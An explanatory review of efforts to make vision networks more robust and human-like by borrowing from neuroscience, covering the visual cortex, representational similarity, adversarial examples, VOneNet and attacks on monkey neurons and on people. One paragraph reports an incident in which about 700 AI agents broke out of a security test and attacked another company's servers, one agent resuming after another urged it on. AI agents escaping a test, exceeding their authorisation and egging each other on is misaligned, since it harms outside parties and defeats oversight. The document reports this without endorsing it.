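# Using neuroscience and human behaviour to make AI models more robust and more human-like

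## Brains, neural representations and the meanings of robustness

Machine-learning researchers and neuroscientists have tried to make AI models more robust and more human-like by borrowing from brains and human behaviour. A robust model keeps its accuracy when its inputs change. A human-like model makes the same choices as people, including the same mistakes. Most of this work concerns vision, particularly networks that name the object in a photograph. A smaller part concerns speech and language.

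Researchers look to the brain for robustness because people can recognise a dog through fog, in a pencil sketch or on a grainy screen, while much smaller changes can make a neural network misidentify an image. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a survey of what neuroscience could offer AI safety, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) show a photograph of a chihuahua that ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, confidently labels a microwave after a change too small for people to see. They argue that engineers could build the brain's robustness into AI if researchers could work out how its sensory systems achieve it.

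### The visual pathway

Primates, including people, recognise objects mainly with the ventral visual pathway, a series of areas in the cortex. Signals from the eyes reach the primary visual cortex (V1) at the back of the head, continue through V2 and V4, and arrive in the inferior temporal cortex (IT). Each neuron along the way responds only to a limited patch of the visual field, its receptive field. According to *Reunification of Object and View-Center Background Information*, receptive fields near the centre of gaze measure 0.5 to 2 degrees across in V1, typically 2 to 10 degrees in V4, and 10 to 30 degrees in IT. (A thumb at arm's length covers about 2 degrees.)

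In the mid-twentieth century, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found two main types of cell in the V1 of cats, as Lindsay (2020) recounts in *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System*. A simple cell fires most when a light or dark bar lies at a particular angle in a particular place. A complex cell also responds most to one angle, but it responds just as strongly when the bar shifts a little. Hubel and Wiesel concluded that a complex cell probably combines the outputs of several simple cells that respond to the same angle in slightly different places.

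V2 receives most of its cortical input from V1, and its neurons also respond to longer edges, angles, curves and natural textures. Hassanpour, Merlin and colleagues (2024), in *Primate V2 Receptive Fields Derived from Anatomically Identified Large-Scale V1 Inputs*, traced which V1 cells feed individual V2 sites in macaque monkeys. A weighted sum of those V1 cells' responses predicted how the V2 sites responded to striped patterns and accounted for V2's greater sensitivity to texture. At this step, at least, fairly simple arithmetic on simple features explains much of how more complex ones arise.

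Neurons in V4 respond to the curvature of an object's outline at a particular position on the object, such as a bulge on its right side. *Hierarchical feature binding in a spiking neural network model* (Gardner, McCarthy and colleagues, 2026) describes how neurons in the next areas, which are part of IT, appear to combine several of these pieces of outline. Further along, IT neurons respond to whole shapes and faces, largely regardless of their size or position.

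### A convolutional network, layer by layer

A convolutional neural network (CNN) receives an image as a grid of pixels, each represented by three numbers for its brightness in red, green and blue. The network's first layer has a set of filters, each a small grid of weights. The network places a filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each brightness by the corresponding weight, adds up the products, and repeats this at every position. The resulting grid of sums is called a feature map, and it shows where the filter's pattern occurs in the image.

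A single row of pixels with brightnesses 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 can illustrate the steps. The row contains one edge, from dark to light. Sliding a filter with weights −1, 0, +1 along it gives 0, 1, 1, 0, so the filter responds only at the edge. Rectification then sets any negative sum to zero, so an edge from light to dark produces no response. Finally, max-pooling keeps only the largest value in each neighbourhood. If the neighbourhood covers all four positions, the pooled value is 1, and it stays 1 when the edge moves one pixel to the left. The filter behaves like a simple cell and the pooled unit like a complex cell.

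The network repeats this sequence several times, so later units cover more of the image and respond to more complex patterns. The last layers are usually fully connected, meaning each unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. The final layer has one unit per category. During training, the backpropagation algorithm adjusts all the weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's output is.

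Modern CNNs resemble V1 because they descend from the Neocognitron, a 1980 model that Kunihiko Fukushima based on Hubel and Wiesel's findings. It alternated layers of "S-cells" and "C-cells". CNNs became popular in 2012, when an eight-layer network called AlexNet far outperformed its rivals on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in a thousand categories.

Engineers deliberately built the stacked layers and growing receptive fields into CNNs, so these features are weak evidence that a CNN works like the visual system. Lindsay therefore looks for matches that nobody designed. In a 2014 study, the last layer of a network trained to recognise objects best predicted the activity of IT neurons in macaques, and the layer before it best predicted V4. But a standard CNN passes each image through once, from first layer to last, while cortex also has connections within areas and back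 to earlier ones. In *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026) recorded face-selective neurons in macaques and found that they at first encode a face like any other object. About 100 milliseconds after the picture appears, the whole population switches, in under 20 milliseconds, to a different code that helps to tell one face from another. A unit in AlexNet cannot do this because its code is fixed.

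### Representations and their similarity

A representation is the pattern of activity an input produces in a brain area or a network layer. Researchers write it as a list of numbers, one per neuron or unit. Such a list can hold a lot of information. According to *Large-scale high-density brain-wide neural recording in nonhuman primates*, scientists can accurately reconstruct the face a monkey is looking at from the activity of a few hundred neurons.

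Comparing a brain with a network is awkward, because no neuron corresponds to any particular unit and the two lists differ in length. Representational similarity analysis avoids the problem by first comparing images within each system. Suppose that three neurons respond to three images as follows:

- dog: (3, 4, 0)
- cat: (4, 3, 0)
- truck: (0, 3, 4)

One common measure of how alike two responses are is the cosine: multiply the two lists entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the product of the lists' lengths. The length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and here all three lengths are 5. Dog and cat give (3×4 + 4×3 + 0×0) / (5×5) = 24/25 = 0.96. Dog and truck give 12/25 = 0.48, and cat and truck give 9/25 = 0.36. The table of these values describes the representation:

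| | Dog | Cat | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| Cat | 0.96 | 1 | 0.36 |
| Truck | 0.48 | 0.36 | 1 |

Suppose that a network layer with four units responds to the same images with (1, 2, 2, 0) for the dog, (2, 0, 1, 2) for the cat and (2, 1, 2, 0) for the truck. Each vector has length 3, so the similarities are 4/9 = 0.44 for dog and cat, 8/9 = 0.89 for dog and truck, and 6/9 = 0.67 for cat and truck. This layer groups the dog with the truck, perhaps because both photographs have a similar background. The correlation between the neurons' three similarities (0.96, 0.48, 0.36) and the layer's (0.44, 0.89, 0.67) is about −0.76, so the two systems organise these images in nearly opposite ways. Real studies use many more images, and many of them record dissimilarity instead, which leaves the final correlation unchanged.

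The other common method is regression, which predicts each neuron's response as a weighted sum of the network's units. Lindsay notes that regression can pick out the units that matter for a given neuron, while similarity analysis uses the whole population at once and works on any kind of response, including people's behaviour.

Sucholutsky, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Getting aligned on representational alignment*, define representational alignment as the extent to which the internal representations of two systems agree. They distinguish three aims, which are measuring that agreement, bringing two systems into a shared space where researchers can compare them directly, and increasing the agreement by changing at least one system. Attempts to make models more brain-like mostly pursue the third, for instance by penalising differences from the brain during training.

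### Kinds of robustness

The word "robust" means little until someone names the change that the model is supposed to withstand.

Common corruptions are ordinary kinds of image damage, such as noise, blur, fog or compression, that no attacker has chosen. The best-known test, ImageNet-C, applies them to ImageNet photographs. Robustness to one corruption may not carry over to others. Lindsay reported in 2020 that training networks on one type of noise helped them handle that type but not new ones.

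An out-of-distribution input is of a kind that was absent or rare in the training data. The widely used Model-vs-Human benchmark contains 17 sets of images that are out-of-distribution for networks trained on ImageNet, including sketches, silhouettes, edge maps and pictures with altered textures. It also includes 85,120 responses from 90 people who classified these images in a laboratory, according to *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026).

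Whether an input is out-of-distribution depends on the model's training data. *LAION-C* (2025) argues that ImageNet-C often no longer tests anything unfamiliar in models trained on web-scale data, because blurred and compressed pictures are everywhere on the web. It introduces a benchmark of more unusual distortions for these models. A blurred photograph is therefore still a common corruption for a newer model, but it can be out-of-distribution only for an older one.

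An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly and deliberately so that the model errs while people see no relevant change. Hoak, Li and McDaniel, in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, give the usual definition as a maximisation, which amounts to:

x_adv = x + δ*, where δ* is the δ that maximises L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the original image, y its label, L the model's loss and δ the change to the pixels. The attacker looks for the change that maximises the loss without exceeding the perturbation budget ε. The bars denote the size of δ, usually measured as the largest change to any single pixel value. With a budget of 4/255, a pixel value of 120 on the usual scale from 0 to 255 can become anything from 116 to 124.

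Such small changes can matter because an image has so many pixels. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 numbers. Suppose each number runs from 0 to 1, and a unit adds them all up with weights of +1 or −1. Random noise that moves every number up or down by 4/255 typically shifts the sum by about 6, because most of the changes cancel out. An attacker who knows the weights can choose the direction of each change so that they all add up, which shifts the sum by 150,528 × 4/255, or about 2,361. Real networks are more complicated, but the example shows why a model that copes well with noise can still fail under attack.

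Mineault and colleagues describe one explanation for why networks are so vulnerable. Some features of an image still predict its category when conditions change, while others work equally well on ordinary images but fail after a small shift. The fragile features are far more numerous, and training that rewards only accuracy on ordinary images does not discourage a network from using them.

The standard defence is adversarial training, in which engineers generate adversarial examples throughout training and train the model on them with the correct labels. A model can also appear robust because of gradient masking, a defect that hides the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Attacks that need this direction then fail, even though there are still changes to the input that would cause errors.

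### Robust and human-like are different properties

Suppose a person and two models classify the same ten noisy images, and each gets eight right. The person and model A get the first two images wrong, while model B gets the third and fourth wrong. The models are equally robust to this noise, but only model A gets the same images wrong as the person.

Error consistency puts a number on the difference. It compares how often two observers are right or wrong on the same images with how often they would be by chance, given their accuracies:

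κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two independent observers who are each right 80% of the time agree on 0.8×0.8 + 0.2×0.2 = 68% of images. Model A agrees with the person on all ten, so κ = 1. Model B agrees on six, so κ = (0.60 − 0.68) / 0.32 = −0.25. The correction matters most when accuracy is high. As *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) points out, two observers with 95% accuracy agree on 90.5% of images even if their errors are independent.

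By this measure, models can be robust without being human-like. On *LAION-C*, which includes 11,400 human trials, the best models often beat even the best human observers, yet error consistency between people and models ranged only from 0 to about 0.4. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026), people's errors agreed more with other people's errors than with those of almost any model. Training for robustness does not necessarily close the gap. People often mistake one category for another much more than the reverse. *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (2026) includes an index of how widely such one-way confusions spread across categories. People scored 0.712, ordinary CNNs about 0.45, and two groups of networks with robustness training only 0.503 and 0.583.

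A human-like model need not be robust to attack either. Hoak and colleagues compared 144 vision models and found that a model's average score on tests of human-like behaviour explained at most 6% of the variation in accuracy under attack. Some individual tests, especially those of texture, predicted this accuracy much better. The study allowed only very small perturbations, and a correlation across existing models cannot show how deliberately making a model more human-like would affect its robustness.

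The two goals conflict when a model makes no errors. Such a model cannot share any errors with people, so its error consistency with them is zero, as *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) points out. Its perfect score would please an engineer, but a neuroscientist would count it as a mismatch with human vision.

### What researchers can transfer

The most direct thing to copy from the brain is its circuit structure. For example, an engineer can give a network's first layer filters that respond like V1 cells, or add connections within a layer like those in cortex. This requires knowing how the visual system is wired, but no brain recordings during training.

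The second candidate is recorded brain activity. Researchers show images to an animal or a person, record the responses, and train a network to produce similar representations. Because recording time is scarce, some first train a digital twin, which is a network that predicts how the recorded neurons would respond to any image. They then use its predictions in place of new recordings.

Findings about behaviour are more general. For instance, experiments have shown that CNNs rely more on texture and less on shape than people do. Researchers can act on such a finding by changing the training images. Lindsay describes a dataset that keeps the shapes of objects but varies their textures, and training on it reduced the networks' reliance on texture.

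Finally, researchers train models on individual human judgements. People say which two of three pictures are most alike, which category an ambiguous image belongs to, or which part of a picture matters for naming it, and the model learns to give the same answers.

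## Whether the brain is a good model to copy

The case for copying the brain is that people recognise objects through changes that make a neural network fail, so the brain must represent images in some way that the network has not learned, and engineers may be able to transfer it. Fabian Sinz and colleagues argued along these lines in 2019, attributing the difference to inductive biases, the built-in preferences that lead a learner to pick one rule over another when both fit the training data. In their view, brains have better biases than networks do, and neuroscience can help to find them. In 2023 Anthony Zador and colleagues called more broadly for research in NeuroAI, the field that joins neuroscience and AI, arguing that animals have abilities in sensing and moving that AI still lacks. The Transmitter's *What the brain can teach artificial neural networks* also lists flexibility and more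 efficient use of data and energy among the hoped-for gains.

### The argument from robust perception

Zador is also a co-author of *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, in which Mineault and colleagues explain the brain's advantage by distinguishing robust features from fragile ones. In a set of training photographs, the outline of the ears and a faint, fine-grained pattern in the fur might separate cats from dogs equally well. An ordinary network can come to rely on the fur pattern, which an attacker can reverse without changing anything a person would notice. But an animal has to recognise things in rain, at dusk and from odd angles. Mineault and colleagues argue that evolution, over a very long search, selected perceptual systems whose biases hold up in real environments.

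They add that adversarial examples are a human-centred problem. A changed image counts as adversarial only because people see nothing wrong with it, so it makes sense to look for a solution in human vision, and perhaps in that of other primates and rodents. They make a similar case for out-of-distribution inputs. Someone who has never seen a pink elephant can still name one, probably because human vision represents colour separately from shape, and an AI model that kept the two apart could do the same. They propose studying digital twins to find out how sensory systems form such robust representations.

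An obvious objection is that humans are not safe. They wage war, favour their own group and fall for manipulation, and a faithful copy of a brain would share these tendencies. Mineault and colleagues accept this and propose copying only selected properties, such as robust perception and the capacity for cooperation. They expect this to be easiest when researchers copy what the brain computes, or the algorithm it uses, rather than its physical details. The proposal seems reasonable for object recognition, because researchers can measure directly whether a model's accuracy under noise or attack improves. But training on recorded brain activity is not very selective, because it makes a network more like the recorded neurons in whatever they represent, and researchers do not know in advance which part of the signal is responsible for the robustness.

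Zador has since suggested that AI developers learn from a different feature of animals, in which a small set of wants keeps lasting control over a much larger cognitive system. His essay *What AI can learn from hunger* (2026), written for the neuroscience news site The Transmitter, starts from an incident in July 2026, when roughly 700 of OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a security test and attacked the servers of another company, Hugging Face. One agent wrote that they should not do unauthorised harm, then went back to work when another urged it to keep going. Zador concludes that the agents knew the attack was wrong but did not care, where "care" means only that the knowledge changes what a system does. His suggestion is still a proposal, and experiments that make vision networks more brain-like do not test it, because they change how a model perceives rather than its goals.

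### What AI has taken from neuroscience so far

Supporters of NeuroAI often point to history as evidence that neuroscience helps AI. According to The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence*, John von Neumann's 1945 report on the architecture of the modern computer cited only one work, a founding paper of computational neuroscience. Gershman (2024) examines such claims in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?* and argues that AI researchers took loose inspiration from the brain, while ideas mostly flowed from AI to neuroscience.

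Vision research has advanced both with and without ideas from the brain. The Neocognitron borrowed from the visual cortex, but backpropagation did not come from recordings of neurons. Neuroscientists now use networks that engineers built to sort photographs as models of the inferior temporal (IT) cortex.

Even the loose inspiration that artificial networks took from the brain was not very accurate. They grew out of a 1943 idea by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, who described a neuron as a simple switch that adds up its inputs and fires if the total passes a threshold. In Quanta Magazine (2025), the science historian Matthew Cobb calls their framework "complete rubbish" as a description of how nervous systems are wired. This could be a reason to copy the brain more closely, since a crude imitation worked so well, or a sign that the brain's details never mattered much.

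*The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* takes a sceptical view of copying the brain. Many of the developments behind AI's recent success moved away from neuroscience, and the essay predicts that this will continue. One example is the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, which has no internal dynamics and cannot tell time. If models this unlike a brain keep improving as developers add data and computing power, borrowing structure from the brain may be wasted effort.

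The argument from scale is strong for common corruptions but weaker for adversarial examples. The best models trained on web-scale data now often beat people even on quite unusual distortions, with no help from neuroscience. But Mineault and colleagues report that the models most robust against adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of tiny images, took about as much computing power to train as GPT-3.5 and still lagged behind people. They cite a prediction that human-level robustness on ImageNet would take several orders of magnitude more computing power than GPT-4. They also doubt that any dataset can cover every unusual input, because rare events combine. For example, a self-driving car might meet a child running into the road in a snowstorm at a broken traffic light.

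Andrew Lampinen, who works on both AI and cognitive science, thinks cognitive science gives AI researchers methods to use more than mechanisms to copy. Controlled experiments like those psychologists run on people can help engineers find out what a model has learned, even if the model copies nothing from the brain.

### Whether networks and brains converge anyway

Copying the brain would be unnecessary if networks arrived at its representations by themselves. Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed a similar idea in 2024, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks trained on large and varied data tend towards the same representations. They reason that all networks learn from the same world, and that only one way of representing it fits a large enough sample. A network trained on every sort of dog, cat and truck would therefore place dogs nearer to cats than to trucks,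 whatever its architecture. Huh and colleagues speculate that the brain's visual representations follow the same pattern.

Mineault (2026), in *Platonic Representations in visual cortex*, examines how well the brain fits the Platonic representation hypothesis. He notes that if the hypothesis were exactly true, the best course would be to wait for AI models to improve. It has some support, because representations change similarly from one stage to the next in brains and in networks. But networks explain only about half of the variance in the responses of IT neurons, and that figure has barely changed in ten years.

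Neither of two 2025 studies found that networks get steadily closer to the brain's representations as they improve. Linsley, Feng and Serre, cited by Mineault, found that vision networks with an accuracy above about 70% explain less of the variance in high-level visual neurons and agree less with human judgements. Gokce and Schrimpf found that agreement with neurons levels off as training data grows, while agreement with human behaviour keeps improving.

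Researchers normally use a network's units to predict the activity of neurons. Sabine Muzellec and Kohitij Kar of York University in Canada also did the reverse, and found another mismatch. If a brain represents features A and B, and a network represents A, B, C and D, the network can predict everything in the brain, but the brain cannot predict C or D. Their test, described in SciTechDaily's *Scientists Discover AI Models May Not Think Like the Brain After All*, used 1,320 photographs and realistic synthetic images, plus 300 outlines, drawings and other altered versions of the same objects. The networks predicted the neurons fairly well, but the neurons failed to predict many of the networks' features. This imbalance did not appear when the researchers compared one brain with another, so noisy recordings alone probably do not explain it.

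The features that networks have and brains lack may be the brittle ones. Mineault suggests that networks, which face fewer constraints than brains, pick up many features that do not generalise. He notes in support that neurons predict adversarially trained networks better than ordinary ones. Kar also reports that the parts of a model that match the brain are better at predicting human behaviour. If this is right, the most useful thing to take from the brain may be a limit on what a network represents, rather than a feature the network lacks. But the adversarial training result also suggests that a network can lose some of its un-brain-like features without any brain data.

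Mineault also discusses how the brain spreads its activity over many dimensions. In 2019 Stringer and colleagues ranked the dimensions of mouse V1 responses by how much each varies across images, and found that the variance of the Nth dimension falls as 1/N^α, with α close to 1. The hundredth dimension therefore has about a hundredth of the variance of the first. They argue that if α were smaller, the minor dimensions would contribute so much that a tiny change to the image could change the response abruptly, and that if α were larger, the code would have less room for detail. Kong and colleagues found a similar value in macaque V1 in 2022. V1 seems to carry about as much detail as it can while still responding smoothly, and a network that responds smoothly is harder to disrupt with small changes to its input.

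Neuroscientists disagree about how much such comparisons explain. Mesa (2026) reports in *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* that several teams are spending tens of millions of dollars to train networks on vast amounts of brain data. She also describes an exchange in *The Journal of Neuroscience* between Mineault and Bing Wen Brunton about whether models that predict brain activity also help to explain it. The same doubt applies to digital twins, because a twin could predict every response in V4 without showing engineers which property makes V4 robust.

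### Attacks on a monkey's neurons

All of this assumes that brains resist the attacks that fool networks. That is hard to check because the strongest attacks use detailed knowledge of the network. Nobody has such knowledge of a brain, and changing pixels at random is a poor substitute for an attack that uses it.

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, found a way to attack a monkey's IT cortex directly. They recorded from 21 sites, each of which is the combined firing of the neurons near one electrode. For each site and image they looked for the change to the image that would move the response furthest:

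s(x, ε) = the largest |r(x) − r(x + δ)| with ‖δ‖ < ε

Here r(x) is the site's response to image x, and δ is the change to the pixels. Guo and colleagues divided s by the standard deviation of the site's responses to many unaltered images. A value of 1 means the attack moves the response by about as much as responses normally vary between images. This puts neural responses, measured in spikes per second, and network responses, measured in arbitrary units, on the same scale.

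They measured the size of δ as the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values, which range from 0 to 1. Turning one pixel from black to white changes its red, green and blue values by 1 each, which gives a size of √3, or about 1.73. A change of size 1, spread evenly over the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 image, changes each value by 1/√150,528, or about 0.0026, which is less than one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

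The attack ran in a daily loop:

- The researchers used an adversarially trained ResNet-50 as a rough model of the IT sites and calculated attacks against it.
- They showed the monkey the original and altered images for 100 milliseconds each, in shuffled order, and counted the spikes.
- They retrained the model on these responses and calculated new attacks for the next day.

The loop ran for six days. Between the second day and the sixth, the effect of the smallest attacks on the neurons grew 2.7-fold.

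In a standard ResNet-50, attacks changed the units' responses by more than ten times their normal variation. The monkey IT sites were about ten times less sensitive, as supporters of copying the brain would expect. But units in two adversarially trained networks were slightly less sensitive than the IT sites. The comparison favours the neurons, because Guo and colleagues had full access to the networks but only an approximate model of the neurons. With a better model, they could only have found the neurons to be more sensitive.

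The attacks also overrode the sites' apparent preferences. For 17 sites, the researchers took images from the category that drove the site least and altered them to raise its firing. On average, a change of size 4 was enough to match the response to the site's preferred category. At size 10, the altered images produced an average of 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for the preferred category, though they usually looked nothing like it. When 50 people judged whether two images shown in quick succession were identical, they detected the smallest changes, of size 1, with 51% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%.

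The monkey might still have recognised a dog correctly, because each attack targeted only one site, while recognition draws on many. An attack that disrupts one site in a hundred may hardly affect the overall result. Guo and colleagues suggest that IT as a whole, or some later area, may correct the errors of single sites. Alternatively, they suggest that primates' object recognition may not be robust. They did not test the monkey's behaviour, so their experiment does not show which is true.

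### Attacks on people

A few experiments have looked at behaviour. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, calculated attacks against ten CNNs at once, after adding a layer that blurs the edges of an image as the eye does. They hoped a change that fooled all ten would fool people too. They changed no pixel value by more than 32 steps out of 255. People can see a change of this size, but it does not normally stop them from recognising the object.

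In the experiment, 38 people saw an image for about 65 milliseconds, followed by a burst of random patterns that cut short their processing of it. They then chose between two categories: cat or dog, spider or snake, broccoli or cabbage. Some images were unaltered, and others carried an attack pattern designed to push the answer towards the wrong category. A third set of images carried the same kind of pattern upside down. The flipped pattern covers just as much of the picture, so it shows how much harm comes simply from making an image messier.

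Most participants did worse on the attacked images than on either of the others:

| Pair of categories | Participants | Less accurate than on unaltered images | Less accurate than with the flipped pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat or dog | 35 | 29 | 22 |
| Spider or snake | 24 | 19 | 16 |
| Broccoli or cabbage | 32 | 21 | 23 |

Across all trials, the difference from the flipped pattern was clear for pets and vegetables and borderline for spiders and snakes. Elsayed and colleagues also showed people images for which both answers were wrong, such as an aeroplane altered towards "dog", with slightly larger changes of 40 steps. People chose the attacker's category more often than chance for all three pairs. This shows that the attacks add some information about the target category that people pick up, as well as spoiling the image.

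Guo and colleagues object that the changes were too large for us to learn much about the adversarial examples engineers usually study. By their measure, a change of 32 steps per pixel has a size of 48.7, whereas they kept their own changes to 10 or less. They point out that anyone can fool people with a change larger than about 20 by pasting another object into the picture. The flipped patterns partly counter this objection, because they were just as large but did less harm. But the study is still weak evidence about very small changes.

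Forced choices can also exaggerate how much people and networks have in common. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, reported that people could predict how a machine would label many kinds of adversarial image, including some that look like television static. A year later, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* described five experiments that varied the images, the answer choices and the method of attack. Once the researchers controlled for these, agreement between people and networks fell almost to chance. Much of the earlier agreement seems to have come from people making educated guesses, for example by matching a colour in the image to one of the available answers, which doesn't mean the images fooled them.

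Several members of the 2018 team returned to the question in Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, and found that subtle changes designed to fool networks shift people's choices too. But a network may confidently call an elephant a clock, while a person might dismiss the same change as a flaw in the picture. A shift in someone's choices shows that human vision is sensitive to the change, but not that the person sees a clock.

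### What is left to copy

An ordinary network still has something to gain from becoming more like IT, because IT sites are much steadier under attack than its units. But adversarial training already produces units that are at least as steady, so making individual units behave like IT sites is unlikely to beat this standard defence against small attacks. It could still be worthwhile if it reduced accuracy less, needed less computing power, or helped with changes that adversarial training does not cover.

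If people are more robust than these neurons, the reason is probably how the brain combines their signals, or what it does after the first glance. In the 2018 experiment, people with unlimited time generally recognised the objects that hurried viewers had misidentified. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that connections within visual areas, and from later areas back to earlier ones, may correct the first impression, which would give engineers something specific to copy. Less encouragingly, they also suggest that attacks designed on networks without such connections may not work on a brain that has time to use them, and that people could still be vulnerable to attacks nobody yet knows how to design.

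## Building the structure of the visual system into a network

Engineers can copy the structure of the visual system without making new neural recordings, because neuroscientists have already published detailed measurements of V1. The best-known attempt is VOneNet, a family of networks whose first layers are a fixed model of V1. Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*.

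Dapello and colleagues found that, among 30 networks trained on ImageNet, those that better predicted the responses of 102 macaque V1 neurons were also more accurate under very weak attacks (r = 0.85). The correlation was still 0.73 without the three adversarially trained networks. Resembling V1 might make a network robust, or something else might produce both. To test this, they built a model of V1 into several networks and measured what changed.

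### How VOneNet processes an image

VOneNet replaces the first few layers of an ordinary CNN, such as ResNet-50, with a "VOneBlock" whose weights never change. The later layers learn from ImageNet in the usual way.

The block first applies a set of Gabor filters, which are patches of parallel stripes that fade out towards the edges. Neuroscientists have long used them to describe V1 simple cells. The weight of a Gabor filter at position (x, y) is:

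G(x, y) = 1/(2πσ₁σ₂) × exp[−½(u²/σ₁² + v²/σ₂²)] × cos(2πfu + φ)

where u = x cos θ + y sin θ and v = −x sin θ + y cos θ

Here u is the distance from the filter's centre across the stripes, v is the distance along them, and θ sets their angle. The cosine produces the stripes, with f cycles per degree of the visual field, and φ shifts them sideways. The exponential makes them fade, at a rate set by σ₁ across the stripes and σ₂ along them.

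If f is 2 cycles per degree, σ₁ is 0.25 degrees and φ is 0, the cosine is 1 at the centre, so the weight there is positive. Moving a quarter of a degree across the stripes covers half a cycle. At that point the cosine is −1 and the exponential has fallen to 0.61, so the weight is −0.61 times the central one. The filter therefore has a positive stripe with a negative stripe on either side, and it responds most to a light bar that lies parallel to the stripes on a dark background.

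An ordinary CNN learns its filters during training. VOneNet instead draws most of its filter settings at random from distributions that earlier studies measured in V1 neurons, including their preferred angles, stripe widths and receptive field shapes. The standard version has 512 filters, with stripe widths that vary more than tenfold. The filters need a grid of 25 by 25 pixels, compared with 7 by 7 in the first layer of ResNet-50.

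Next, the block treats half of the filters as simple cells and half as complex cells. For a simple cell, it sets negative responses to zero. For a complex cell, it combines two copies of a filter whose stripes are a quarter of a cycle apart:

C = √[(c₁² + c₂²) / 2]

If the two copies give 3 and 4, C is √(25/2), or about 3.5. Moving a striped pattern sideways might change these responses to 5 and 0, but C would stay the same, like the response of a real complex cell.

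The final step adds noise. A V1 neuron fires a different number of spikes each time an animal sees the same image, and the variance of this number is roughly equal to its mean. The VOneBlock scales its responses to match the spike counts of macaque neurons over 25 milliseconds, then adds random noise to each unit with a variance equal to its response. The average response to an image is 0.324 spikes, which gives a standard deviation of 0.57, so the noise in a typical unit is larger than the signal. The noise stays on both during training and afterwards, so the later layers always receive noisy input.

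### What VOneNet gained

Dapello and colleagues compared VOneNet with an ordinary ResNet-50 and with two versions that other researchers had trained to be robust, one through adversarial training and the other on images with specially chosen noise and altered textures. The table gives the percentage of images each network classified correctly, averaged over the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C and over six attacks.

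| Network | Unaltered images | Common corruptions | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 75.6 | 38.8 | 16.4 |
| VOneNet | 71.7 | 40.0 | 51.1 |
| Adversarial training | 62.4 | 32.3 | 52.3 |
| Noise and texture training | 74.1 | 52.6 | 17.3 |

VOneNet was almost as accurate under attack as the adversarially trained network, and much more accurate on unaltered images. It was also trained without adversarial examples, which take a lot of computation to generate. The benefit also appeared in two other architectures.

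VOneNet is mainly a defence against attacks, because its average gain on corrupted images was only 1.2 percentage points and the results varied widely with the type of corruption. Accuracy rose from 47.0% to 63.3% on pixelated images and from 26.1% to 35.7% on images blurred as if by frosted glass, but it fell from 43.6% to 30.1% in fog and from 38.8% to 28.5% at low contrast.

The attacks were also very weak. Among those that limited the change to each pixel, the strongest allowed a change of 1/255 of the pixel's range, and the weakest allowed a quarter of that, which is too small for many screens to display. Under the 1/255 attack alone, VOneNet's accuracy was 30.3%, while an ordinary ResNet-50 scored about 1%. When the limit was 4/255, VOneNet's accuracy fell nearly to chance. The adversarially trained network had learned to resist changes of exactly that size, so the near tie in the table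 overstates VOneNet's robustness relative to that network.

### Which parts of the model helped

To find out which parts of V1 mattered, Dapello and colleagues trained six more networks, each with one component of the VOneBlock removed or altered. The table shows how many percentage points each network gained or lost relative to the full VOneNet.

| Change to the VOneBlock | Unaltered images | Common corruptions | Attacks |
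|---|---|---|---|
| Filter settings drawn evenly from the biological range | −0.5 | −1.1 | +0.4 |
| No filters with fine stripes | −4.7 | +1.9 | −3.8 |
| No filters with broad stripes | +0.1 | −0.7 | −1.6 |
| No complex cells | +0.8 | +0.6 | −4.5 |
| No simple cells | −2.1 | −4.8 | −2.0 |
| No noise | +2.6 | +1.5 | −30.6 |

The noise contributed far more to accuracy under attack than any other part of VOneNet. VOneNet was 34.7 points more accurate under attack than an ordinary ResNet-50, and removing the noise reduced that lead by 30.6 points. On unaltered and corrupted images, the network did slightly better without the noise.

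When Dapello and colleagues added the same kind of noise to the first block of an ordinary ResNet-50, it produced less than half of VOneNet's total improvement on attacks and corruptions. The V1 filters more than doubled the benefit of the noise, although they did little without it.

In another test, they trained VOneNet with noise and then switched the noise off before attacking it. The network kept more than half of its gain in robustness. The noise seems to help mostly during training, by forcing the later layers to learn representations that are robust to small disturbances.

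When Dapello and colleagues ignored how common each setting is in real V1 neurons and drew evenly from the same ranges, the network was about as robust as before (first row of the table). This suggests that a network may not need to copy V1 closely. However, *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023) argues that a V1-like front end helps only if its representations match those of V1. The two results may be compatible, since the evenly drawn filters are still V1-like, but they don't show how exact the match has to be.

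### The dispute over VOneNet's robustness

Noise can make a network look more robust than it is by masking its gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. If the network adds new noise each time it runs, this direction keeps changing, and a simple attack may change the input in the wrong direction.

Hoak and colleagues had to leave all seven VOne models out of their comparison of vision models because AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, would not run on them. They attributed this to altered or masked gradients and suggested that earlier studies might have overestimated the models' robustness. If so, the strongest result for a V1-like front end would be partly an artefact of the test.

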